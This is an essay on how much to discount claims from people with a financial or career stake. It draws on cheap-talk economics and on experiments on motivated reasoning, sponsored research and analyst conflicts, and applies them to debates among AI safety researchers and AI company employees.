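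Economists study this problem as *cheap talk*, meaning messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot verify. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the speaker can credibly say only which of several ranges the truth lies in, such as "a lot" or "a little", rather than give an exact number.

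Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works through what economists call the uniform-quadratic case, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and what that side wants. For example, a funder might be deciding how much to give an alignment lab. The lab needs somewhere between nothing and $1 million, and the funder wants to give exactly what it needs. The lab's director knows that amount and always wants $50,000 more, a bias of 1/20 of the range.

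Suppose she can say that the need is small, medium or large. The funder responds to each message with the midpoint of its range. For her to be honest, a lab right on the border between "small" and "medium" must do equally well with either message. The grant she wants, which is the border plus the bias, must therefore lie halfway between the two grants on offer. A few lines of algebra show that each range then has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With p messages these extra lengths add up to 2 × bias × p(p − 1), and they have to fit into a total length of 1:

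2 × bias × p(p − 1) < 1

With a bias of 1/20, there can be at most three messages, because three need 0.6 of the range and four would need 1.2. The three ranges run from $0 to about $133,000, from there to $467,000, and from there to $1 million, and the grants are about $67,000, $300,000 and $733,000. A director whose lab needs $400,000 would like $450,000, but if she says "large" she gets $733,000, which is further from what she wants than the $300,000 she gets by telling the truth. She doesn't exaggerate because the messages are too coarse for her to ask for only slightly more.

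With a bias of 1/10, the speaker can send at most two different messages. With a bias of 1/4 or more, she sends the same message whatever the need, so the funder learns nothing. Even when the bias is small, Dean notes, there is always another equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the funder ignores her.

The ranges also differ in precision, since "small" narrows the need to within $133,000 and "large" only to within $533,000. An admission that the lab needs little is more informative because the director would have liked to say the opposite. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a related result by Morgan and Stocken for a listener who does not know whether the speaker is biased. An unbiased speaker can then credibly report the exact value if it is low enough, but not if it is high. This is close to the logic of statements against interest.

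Few speakers in alignment debates are as calculating as the director, and many would face some penalty if caught exaggerating. Blume and colleagues mention work by Kartik and others in which lying leaves the speaker worse off, and she can reveal the exact truth if there is no upper limit to the values she might report. The model of the director fits best where nobody will ever find out the answer, as when a lab claims that it could not have done the work for less.

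An adviser's interests can also match the listener's on one question and conflict with them on another. Chung and Harbaugh ran an experiment in which an expert advises someone who can choose either of two actions that benefit her, or neither. When the two actions were similar enough, her recommendation persuaded people. When people knew that she gained more from one action, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and more often chose neither. By the same reasoning, the head of an alignment nonprofit may be a good adviser on which of her two projects to fund, if she would gladly run either, but a poor one on whether to fund alignment research at all.

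### Why agreement among colleagues adds little

A listener might hope to overcome the discount by asking more people. But even colleagues who don't simply echo their boss, as Goldman's junior researcher did, read the same papers, hear the same arguments at lunch and often own the same shares. If n equally accurate sources have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as good as this many independent ones:

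n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent sources, or 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5). A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more never brings the total above two. If the correlation is 0.1, ten sources are worth about 5.3, so a funder would learn more from a few people in different countries and professions than from a whole department.

The relevant correlation is between the experts' errors, because experts who are all correct will also agree. In the testing law example, using the figures already given, if the company's engineers share one uncertain bias with a variance of 16 and each has an independent error with a variance of 4, their errors have a correlation of 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. Ten of these engineers therefore provide as much evidence as about 1.2 engineers whose errors are fully independent.

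With yes-or-no claims, agreement can become less convincing as more people agree. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a company's culture makes all its researchers endorse a claim whatever they think of it, and that otherwise each reports her own independent impression, which is right 80 percent of the time. One endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and two together have a ratio of 1.6. Ten out of ten have a ratio of only 1.1, because ten independent people would seldom all agree, even about something true, so unanimity suggests that the culture is responsible. If eight endorse the claim and two reject it, the culture can't be determining the answers, and the ratio is 4⁶, or 4,096. Real cultures are never so absolute, so the true figure would be far lower, but a few open dissenters do make the majority more believable.

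Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than uniform evidence does. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) asked whether positive results from several independent instruments confirm more than the same number from one instrument, and they became critics of the thesis. Results from one instrument can sometimes confirm more, because a faulty instrument that gives random readings would be unlikely to repeat itself, so consistency suggests that the instrument works. This reasoning fails for a speaker with a stake, because bias would also make her consistent.

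Looking for additional experts can backfire in another way. *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* (Thordal-Le Quement) models a listener who pays to consult experts one at a time and can't tell which are biased. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones to discourage her from consulting anyone else. As a result, she can be worse off when more experts are available or when a larger share of them is unbiased.

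### How closely people follow the arithmetic

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine the source and the argument in roughly the way Bayes' rule requires. They had 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, a man tells a friend that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. He had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at wowee.com. The students rated how convinced the friend should be. Both the number of experiments and the source affected the ratings, and the extra experiments raised them more when the source was *Science*. Bayes' rule predicts this, because fifty experiments mean little if the email's writer made them up.

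In their other experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they believed an energy drink would work, before and after reading an argument from a consumer watchdog or a junk email. An argument of middling strength, based on praise from athletes, changed their ratings more when it came from the watchdog. With the strongest and weakest arguments, the source made no statistically significant difference. Even the strongest argument from the watchdog raised average belief only to 7.6 out of 10, which may be the ceiling the theory predicts, or may reflect people's reluctance to use the ends of a scale. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, also found ratings broadly consistent with a Bayesian model. These experiments show that people combine the source and the strength of an argument sensibly, but not that they discount by the right amount, since nobody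 knows the right discount for a junk email.

*A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) models a listener who considers how much the speaker gains from her advice and how much she cares about the listener's welfare. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports two tests of such a model. In one, 626 Americans judged advice about credit cards, houses or medicines. For example, the person recommending a card was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to receive a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Trust fell as the bonus rose, but it fell less when the adviser cared about the person being advised.

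The correlation between average ratings and the model's predictions ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, but for individuals it averaged only 0.60. The researchers also fitted three of the model's parameters to the data. A much cruder rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from her benevolence, explained the answers about equally well, so this experiment can't show that people were doing anything like Bayesian reasoning.

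The other experiment is better evidence. Its 555 participants learned that the adviser's reward was tied to their own, for instance because the two would split the bonus. A larger bonus made people trust the advice *more*, as the Bayesian model predicted, while the crude rule predicted the opposite. The instructions explained the shared reward carefully, and the researchers excluded 83 people who still did not understand it.

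A stake that the speaker and listener share is no reason to discount an argument. An Anthropic employee wants to survive as much as anybody does, and that gives her a reason to be right about which safety work matters. Her equity in the company gives her a separate incentive, and a listener has to judge which of the two is more likely to influence what she says about a particular question.

People do less well with some kinds of unhelpful source. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues given by informants with different intentions. They found limits to how well people reasoned about clues that were random or deliberately misleading.

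### Where b comes from

The least reliable input to this calculation is b, because nobody can observe how often a particular person would have endorsed a claim if it were false. Experiments that give people a stake, and comparisons between sponsored and independent studies, suggest rough values for groups. But those values come from other fields and may not carry over to a safety researcher with several million dollars in shares.

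For a single statement, the listener needs only the average value of b. Someone who thinks b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 should use 0.5. It also helps to work out a range. If b is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, an endorsement raises even odds to between 58 and 70 percent, and many decisions would be the same anywhere in that range.

A speaker's b varies from claim to claim. It may be 0.7 when the Anthropic researcher defends her employer's decision to release a model, and close to zero when she explains why an interpretability method failed on a small test network that investors don't know about.

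The listener's existing opinions also affect how biased the speaker seems. Suppose two people both start with b = 0.5 and hear the same endorsement. The first had given the claim a 10 percent chance of being true, and should now think it 79 percent likely that the researcher would have endorsed it regardless. The second had given the claim a 90 percent chance, and should think this only 57 percent likely. Both have reasoned correctly, but they now disagree about her bias as well as the claim. If they expect her bias to last, they will also disagree about how much weight to give her next statement.

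Small differences in b can decide a dispute. Suppose an Anthropic researcher says that safety researchers should join the companies, a MIRI researcher says that they shouldn't, and both have honest impressions that are right 80 percent of the time. If b is the same for both, their claims cancel out. A listener who sets b at 0.3 for the Anthropic researcher and 0.6 for the MIRI researcher ends up 59 percent confident that safety researchers should join. Swapping the two values lowers that to 41 percent. Because people can easily choose values that favour their own side, it is safer to write both down before hearing either argument.

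## How much does a stake change what people believe and say?

Experimenters can give people a stake and see how far it moves their judgements. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a conclusion look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. For example, someone who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her successes more readily than her failures, and concludes from what she remembers that she will do well. Her memories may all be accurate. But she has filtered the evidence as Yudkowsky's clever arguer did for the owner of box B, though she is persuading herself and doesn't know she is doing it.

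If this is right, bias should be largest where the evidence is ambiguous, because clear evidence makes it harder for people to justify the conclusion they want. Wanting to be accurate should help only people who know a better way to reason about the question. Kunda cites experiments in which people who expected to defend their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In another experiment, people who expected this thought harder but did worse, because they gave weight to irrelevant details.

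Comparing employees with outsiders can't show how much a stake changes what people believe and say, because companies hire people who already agree with them. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the stake at random, so the groups start with the same views on average and any later difference comes from the stake.

### Two sides of one lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran experiments based on a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned participants to play the plaintiff or the defendant, gave both sides the same 27 pages of testimony, and asked them to predict what a judge had awarded. Although participants were rewarded for accurate guesses, plaintiffs' predictions averaged almost twice those of defendants (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff 1997, *Creating Convergence*). Pairs with very different predictions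 failed to settle more often, and both sides paid legal fees when that happened.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes how a 1995 version of the experiment checked that the roles caused the effect. Half the participants learned their role before reading the file, and the others learned it only after reading the file and making their predictions. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) compares many such experiments with its own and puts the effect of learning the role first at about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary from person to person. A later replication by Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner found effects of 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations on the same two questions, which is about half the original size but still large.

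Timing matters for paid advisers too. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy and colleagues had online workers recommend one of two investments to a client and paid a commission on one. Some workers learned which investment paid the commission before they examined the two, and others learned afterwards. Everyone knew about the commission when giving advice, but those who had known while examining the investments were more likely to believe that the client would prefer the one that paid them. Schwardmann and colleagues put the difference at 34 percentage points. It seems easier to read evidence in a self-serving way than to abandon an honest opinion already formed. Gneezy's team didn't pay for accurate answers on this question, though, so some advisers may have been making excuses instead of reporting what they believed.

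Outside the laboratory, financial advisers seem to believe their own advice. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research by Linnainmaa and others showing that advisers privately invest in the same underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling. Looking at what a speaker does with her own money works well for detecting liars, but this finding weakens it as a test of whether her stake has biased her. An Anthropic employee who keeps all her shares after she is free to sell them has shown that she is sincere, but she may have persuaded herself.

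### Expert witnesses who thought they had been hired

In the experiment closest to the situation of a professional with a paying employer, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous several sex offenders were. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two standard assessment tools to experts who would return a few weeks later to score files for a large legal case, which did not exist. A retired lawyer spoke to the experts for about fifteen minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. The lawyer also hinted at more paid work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. All the experts then scored the same files, and only four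 of the 108 guessed that they were being deceived.

The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave the offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was wider on the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits that requires a lot of clinical judgement, than on the Static-99, which relies mostly on recorded facts such as earlier convictions. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the offender as more dangerous than a randomly chosen defence expert would 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

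The average gap on the PCL-R was about three points. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher than the defence expert's in 29 percent of the possible pairings. Ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent. Six points can matter a great deal in court, where a score of 30 usually marks someone as dangerous. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders did not predict the differences. Murrie stressed, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that some of the experts showed no bias.

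This is a large effect for $400 and a short talk. In real trials, the selection of experts adds to it. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death penalty cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for anyone. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, note that their earlier studies of real cases could not separate the effect of being on a side from lawyers' choice of sympathetic experts. The experiment could, and it showed that being on a side has an effect by itself.

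Kunda's point about ambiguity also holds up fairly well. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment in which Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 experts on children's testimony to review a police interview with a five-year-old. When the interview was mostly sound, the experts' planned testimony leaned towards the side that had approached them. Despite the summary's title, this bias disappeared when the officer's questions were blatantly suggestive. McAuliff and Arter point out that most real evidence lies between very good and very bad, so the bias may be common.

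In that experiment the side affected what the experts planned to talk about, but had no significant effect on how accurate they thought the child was. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found something similar in Germany. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse and a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Participants working for the defence chose more evidence against the child's statement than those working for the victim's lawyer, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The defence group also rated the statement about 7 points less credible on a 100-point scale, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

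The difference between 0.047 and 0.06 means little. The researchers had planned for 206 participants but couldn't find enough people with the right knowledge. In earlier work with this kind of letter, one team produced the bias and another, using the same materials, did not. Still, both experiments give some reason to think that a stake affects what experts choose to mention at least as much as what they conclude. A funder who has to rely on an expert with a stake should therefore ask her specific questions, including awkward ones, and not just invite her to make her case.

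### Debaters who draw their opinions by lot

Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether people also persuade themselves outside the laboratory, when they are skilled and care about the result. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The debates covered 19 motions, including one to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement and others on geoengineering and breaking up technology companies. The organisers assign sides at random, as everyone knows, and teams then have fifteen minutes to prepare.

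The researchers questioned debaters just before they began to speak and again after about an hour of debate. They measured three things:

- *Factual beliefs.* Debaters gave the probability that a statement convenient for one side was true, for example that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.
- *Confidence.* They gave the probability that their side of the motion would win most of the other debates taking place at the same time, which had nothing to do with their own skill.
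- *Attitudes.* They divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one whose cause favoured one side of the motion.

After only fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the motion put the probability of facts that favoured it 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did (0.26 standard deviations). They were also 5.9 points more confident that it would win elsewhere (0.23 standard deviations). The difference in charitable giving was only 0.05 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

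Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about 21 percent of the average in earlier laboratory studies, or 28 percent without the charities. The comparison is rough, because the laboratory effects ranged from 0.11 to 1.52 standard deviations. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals prefer to publish large effects, and that laboratory researchers choose tasks that leave a lot of room for self-persuasion. Their own results varied widely by topic. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorists, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

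Listening to the other side did little to narrow these gaps. After the debate the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points, and at the online competitions the gap in confidence went from 6.9 to 7.9. Neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, since they could now name more of the other side's arguments (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). Before the debate, debaters whose politics matched the motion put the convenient facts 4.6 points higher than those whose politics didn't, and afterwards only 1.4 points higher. So an hour of argument reduced the differences that came from debaters' politics, but not those that came from the side they were arguing. By the next day, after at least one debate on another topic, about 80 percent of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained.

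Paying people to be accurate did not clearly reduce the bias either. At the online competitions, where the prize for accuracy was either 5 euros or 50, the larger prize made no difference to factual beliefs. It appeared to cut the gap in confidence from 9 points to 5, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. This is weaker evidence than a tenfold increase in the prize suggests, because even with the larger prize the bias cost a debater only about 2 euros per question in expected winnings. In a German experiment, Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner offered people playing prosecutor or defence counsel 100 euros for predicting a court's ruling, and that did not reduce the bias.

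Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed less bias in their factual beliefs than the others, about 4 points compared with 10, but just as much bias in their confidence. Experts may similarly learn to keep facts separate from advocacy and still overrate the strength of their own case.

### Why people don't notice

Most people can see this kind of bias in others but not in themselves, a pattern the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues called the *bias blind spot*. When Babcock's team warned participants about the bias, the participants expected their opponents to show it but assumed they were immune themselves. The warning changed neither their predictions nor their chance of settling.

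After the experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the forensic experts their own scores so they could compare them with everyone else's. Pacific Standard reports that the experts still blamed people unlike themselves. Those in public service thought private practitioners were vulnerable, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced experts.

An AI company employee's statement that her shares don't affect her views is very weak evidence that they don't. She is probably reporting honestly that she can't feel an effect, but a biased person would nearly always say the same. If 97 percent of unbiased people and 95 percent of biased people would say it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.02. An admission of bias is more useful because listeners learn where to look for the bias, but it doesn't remove it. Karnofsky's remark that he could not claim impartiality while married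 to Anthropic's president is no reason to stop discounting what he says about Anthropic.

Informed outsiders predict the effect of a stake more accurately. Schwardmann and colleagues asked the debates' adjudicators to predict how far the two sides would drift apart. The adjudicators predicted 10.5 points on factual beliefs, compared with an actual 7.8, and 7.7 points on confidence, compared with an actual 7.2. People who know a profession well can apparently estimate how biased its members are on average, even if the members cannot estimate their own bias. Someone who wants to know how much an Anthropic salary affects opinions about Anthropic might ask former employees who now have no shares in the company and no quarrel with it, though such people may be hard to find.

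Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case has had some success in reducing bias. Babcock's team told half of 49 pairs that disputants often overlook such weaknesses, and asked them to list theirs. The two sides' predictions differed by an average of about $4,700 in those pairs and $21,800 in the others, and 4 percent of those pairs failed to settle, against 35 percent of the others. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, repeated the exercise with 468 students from twelve American law schools. The exercise reduced bias in the students' predictions of what a court would award, but not in their views of a fair settlement.

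Stark and Milyavsky also describe a failed attempt to use the exercise with practising lawyers on real cases. The researchers who tried this suggested that people resist the exercise more when they have invested more in the outcome. An alignment researcher who lists the weaknesses of her agenda may therefore estimate better when it will produce results, without becoming any fairer about whether it deserves funding.

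### Bias or different starting points

Some psychologists and political scientists doubt that much of what looks like motivated reasoning is motivated. According to Kunda, critics were already arguing in the 1970s that people drew flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem plausible.

In 2019, James Druckman and Mary McGrath applied a modern version of the argument to climate change, saying that people who reject a scientific report may be trying hard to be accurate but trust different sources. Suppose a company reports that its new AI model passed every safety test, and two readers each start out 50 percent confident that the model is safe. One thinks such a report is four times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't, and so should become 80 percent confident. The other thinks it is only 1.1 times as likely, because she expects companies to report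 success either way, and so should become 52 percent confident. Both have followed Bayes' rule correctly, though to an observer they appear to be interpreting the same evidence to suit themselves.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that many experiments on political bias can't distinguish between these explanations. In these experiments, people rate evidence as weaker when it doesn't suit their party. But Democrats and Republicans also start with different beliefs about the subject, and it is reasonable to doubt a study more if it contradicts other things you have good reason to believe.

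Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2024) reports an experiment designed to separate the effect of people's motives from that of their starting beliefs. Thaler asked Americans factual questions on politically charged subjects such as crime and immigration, and had them give a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that either always told the truth or always told the opposite then said whether the figure was too high or too low, and participants judged which kind of source it was. Since they thought both answers equally likely, a truthful source and a lying source seemed equally likely to them to send either message. The message therefore should not have changed how far they trusted the source, whatever their politics. But people trusted sources more when the message suited their party, which different starting beliefs can't explain.

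Thaler used a similar method in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, and found that people did not put extra trust in news just because it was good, for example about cancer survival or infant mortality. Hoping that things will go well seems to bias people less than politics or self-image does. Nobody has directly tested whether this carries over to AI, but if it does, it is a reason to worry less that researchers believe alignment is solvable because they want to survive, and more that they believe it because they have presented themselves for years as the people solving it.

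Random assignment also answers most of the objection, because drawing lots doesn't change what people believed beforehand. Tappin and colleagues reply that in some of these experiments, someone asked to argue for a position may take the request as a hint that the position is a good one. Debaters have no reason to think this, since they see the draw. The forensic experts are a less clear case, because a lawyer had spoken to them about his side's view, and some may have reasonably treated what he said as information.

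Even the debaters may have shifted their beliefs without wishing to believe their own side. They spent their fifteen minutes looking for arguments, and on average came up with almost one more for their own side than for the other. That imbalance accounted for 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the shift in confidence. Someone with no wish to believe either side could be swayed in this way if she forgot that she had searched harder on one side. The discount should be the same size whether or not such a wish is the cause.

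The listener does have reason to care if the disagreement comes from different starting beliefs. Then the speaker's stake has not distorted anything, new evidence should change her mind, and it is worth finding out which sources she trusts and why. In practice, people arguing about alignment differ in both ways, and the debating competitions suggest that discussion can reduce one difference without changing the other.

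### From experiments to careers

These results give rough values for b, the probability that a speaker would endorse a claim whether or not it was true. Suppose again that a researcher's honest impression is right 80 percent of the time, and that a stake makes the claim look somewhat better to her than it should. In the experiments each side presumably moved about half the distance between them. On that assumption, and with impressions that vary along a bell curve, her endorsements work out as follows:

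| Size of the shift | Endorses a true claim | Endorses a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Equivalent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| As in the debaters' facts and confidence | 83% | 24% | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| As in the forensic experts' largest effect | 90% | 34% | 2.7 | 0.14 |

An endorsement from someone as biased as the debaters keeps about 91 percent of its weight, and one from someone as biased as the forensic experts keeps about 70 percent. People tend to apply much larger discounts when they dismiss an opponent as a paid advocate.

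These experimental estimates are probably too small for an AI company employee, though. The debaters had held their positions for fifteen minutes and the experts had earned $400, whereas an early Anthropic employee may have worked there for five years and hold shares worth tens of millions of dollars. Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers, and Schwardmann and colleagues leave the effect of long-lasting stakes as an open question. The experiments also mostly measured what people believed when they were paid for accuracy, so any deliberate misreporting would add to the effect. Some differences point the other way, since a researcher with a public reputation has more to lose by being wrong than an anonymous participant does, and people gain knowledge as well as loyalty from years in a job.

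Experience would correct the bias if people regularly found out that they had been wrong. Babcock and colleagues doubt that even lawyers learn this way. A lawyer would have to go to trial many times, do worse than expected, and blame his own judgement rather than the judge. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of some 2,000 civil trials in California in which lawyers and clients often turned down settlement offers better than what they then got in court. More experienced lawyers did so just as often. People who choose between an AI company and a government institute have even less chance to learn from experience, because they never get a verdict.

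Vague claims deserve a larger discount than precise ones. If an AI company researcher reports that a monitoring system caught 83 of 100 attempts at sabotage, her statement resembles a score on the Static-99, and her stake can affect it mainly through her choice of test. If she says that her team has made the company more cautious, her claim is much vaguer than anything on the PCL-R. So is a critic's claim that the company's safety work is mostly for show. Many of the claims people rely on when deciding where to work or donate are this vague.

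People seem to bend evidence most when they first examine it, so opinions that someone formed before she had a stake deserve a smaller discount. A funder can use this by having reviewers score proposals before they learn who wrote them or which organisation would benefit. Before applying for a job at an AI company, someone can write down what she thinks of its safety record and what would persuade her to leave, and give the note to a friend who doesn't work there.

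## How far do sponsored or partisan studies lean towards their backers?

Researchers in medicine and finance have counted how often published conclusions suit whoever paid for them. The stakes in these cases are large and last for years, unlike those in most randomised experiments. But the counts are harder to interpret than experimental results, since a company may pay for a drug trial because it has good reason to think the drug works.

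### Drug companies

The broadest count is Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). It combined 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by the makers of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The makers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers had moderate confidence in the evidence for the first figure and low confidence in the evidence for the second.

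Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. The makers' studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, such as how a trial assigns patients to treatments, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions were only 0.83 times as likely to agree with their own results, so part of the lean comes from the write-up.

Two smaller comparisons point the same way. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched 25 industry-sponsored analyses, each combining many trials, with 25 others on similar questions. All the sponsored analyses reached favourable conclusions, against 80 percent of the others, although the effects reported by the two groups did not differ importantly. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared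 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. The drug was favoured in the conclusions of 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies and 21 of 28 independent ones, even though the independent studies measured larger benefits.

A sponsor can also get a good result honestly by choosing a weak rival for its drug. Oostrom (2024) ruled this out in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

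Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in Oostrom's data, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Its chance of being the best drug in the trial rose by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39 percent. Oostrom found that companies do test better drugs and choose weaker rivals, but these figures account for both.

Most of the remaining gap came from which trials companies published. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and adding unpublished trials to the data shrank the gap. Pre-registration also shrank it. Under this rule, which many medical journals adopted in 2005, researchers must announce a trial before running it. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors gained by choosing convenient doses, patients or trial lengths, though they may have made other choices that aren't in her data.

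Not every branch of medicine shows this lean. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no association between industry involvement and the size of effects in cardiovascular trials. However, industry had funded 88 percent of those trials, so there were few trials without industry funding to compare them with.

### Therapists who test their own therapy

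Many psychotherapy researchers invented, teach or practise one of the therapies they compare, though few hold patents. The *allegiance effect* is the tendency of experts to judge in favour of the side that hired them or the theory they prefer.

An early estimate by Luborsky and colleagues in 1999, reported by Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016), attributed 69 percent of the variation in the outcomes of psychotherapy comparisons to the researchers' allegiances. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled thirty meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome, which corresponds to about 7 percent of the variation. The size of the correlation also depended on whether the people measuring it were themselves attached to the idea that allegiance causes bias.

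*Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) tested whether researchers simply favour the therapies that work best. It looked only at therapies for post-traumatic stress that are about equally effective. If researchers' allegiance only reflected which therapies work better, it should have predicted nothing in these 29 comparisons, but it explained 12 percent of the variation in results.

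Some of the lean comes from the choice of comparison treatment, as in drug trials. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011) examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress. Researchers' allegiance to a therapy mattered more where the methods were weaker, and part of its effect came from differences in how well the competing treatments were designed. A researcher who knows her own therapy well can easily compare it with a poorly developed version of someone else's. AI safety researchers can do the same if they spend months tuning their own method for catching deceptive models and only an afternoon tuning the older one.

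*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 240 trials that compared a therapy with a control such as a waiting list or usual care. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large when the researchers had an allegiance to it. The ratio was 2.39 times as large when someone on the team had both invented the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. But in 12 of the 30 groups of trials, the odds ratio was smaller when the researchers had an allegiance.

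The effect was also absent in trials that checked whether therapists had delivered the treatment as intended (a ratio of 0.99, against 1.54 in trials without the check). The 0.99 estimate is encouraging but too imprecise to show that checking removes the bias. Dragioti and colleagues found no significant difference in overall quality between trials with and without allegiance, so a reader who looked only at general quality scores would have missed the bias.

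Some researchers reply that people deliver a therapy better when they believe in it, so their patients really do recover more often. If so, the result is true but may not hold in clinics where nobody shares the inventor's enthusiasm. An alignment technique could likewise work well for the team that built it but less well for other teams.

### Analysts whose banks serve the company

Investment banks earn fees by *underwriting*, or managing the sale of a company's shares to the public. Many also employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) covers 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Regulations kept the underwriters from commenting for the first 25 days. In the next month, analysts at the lead underwriters issued 50 percent more "buy"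 recommendations on these companies than analysts at other firms.

Underwriters' analysts gave worse advice than other analysts. A year later, the shares they had recommended had returned on average 5.3 percentage points less than shares in companies of similar size, while those recommended by other analysts had returned 13.1 points more. Differences in skill don't explain this, because 12 of 14 large brokers did better when they recommended companies that were not their clients. Investors did discount the underwriters' recommendations, which raised share prices by 2.7 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for other analysts' recommendations, but the later returns show that they should have discounted them more.

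*Conflict or Credibility* defends these conflicted analysts by arguing that their reports conveyed favourable inside information that companies could not easily publish themselves. This is reasonable to expect, because an underwriter examines a company closely before selling its shares. People make a similar case for listening to employees of AI companies. But if the extra knowledge had outweighed the bias, the underwriters' picks should have done better than other analysts', and in Michaely and Womack's sample they did much worse. That doesn't settle the question for AI, because outsiders know far less about an unreleased model than a stock analyst can learn from a company's accounts.

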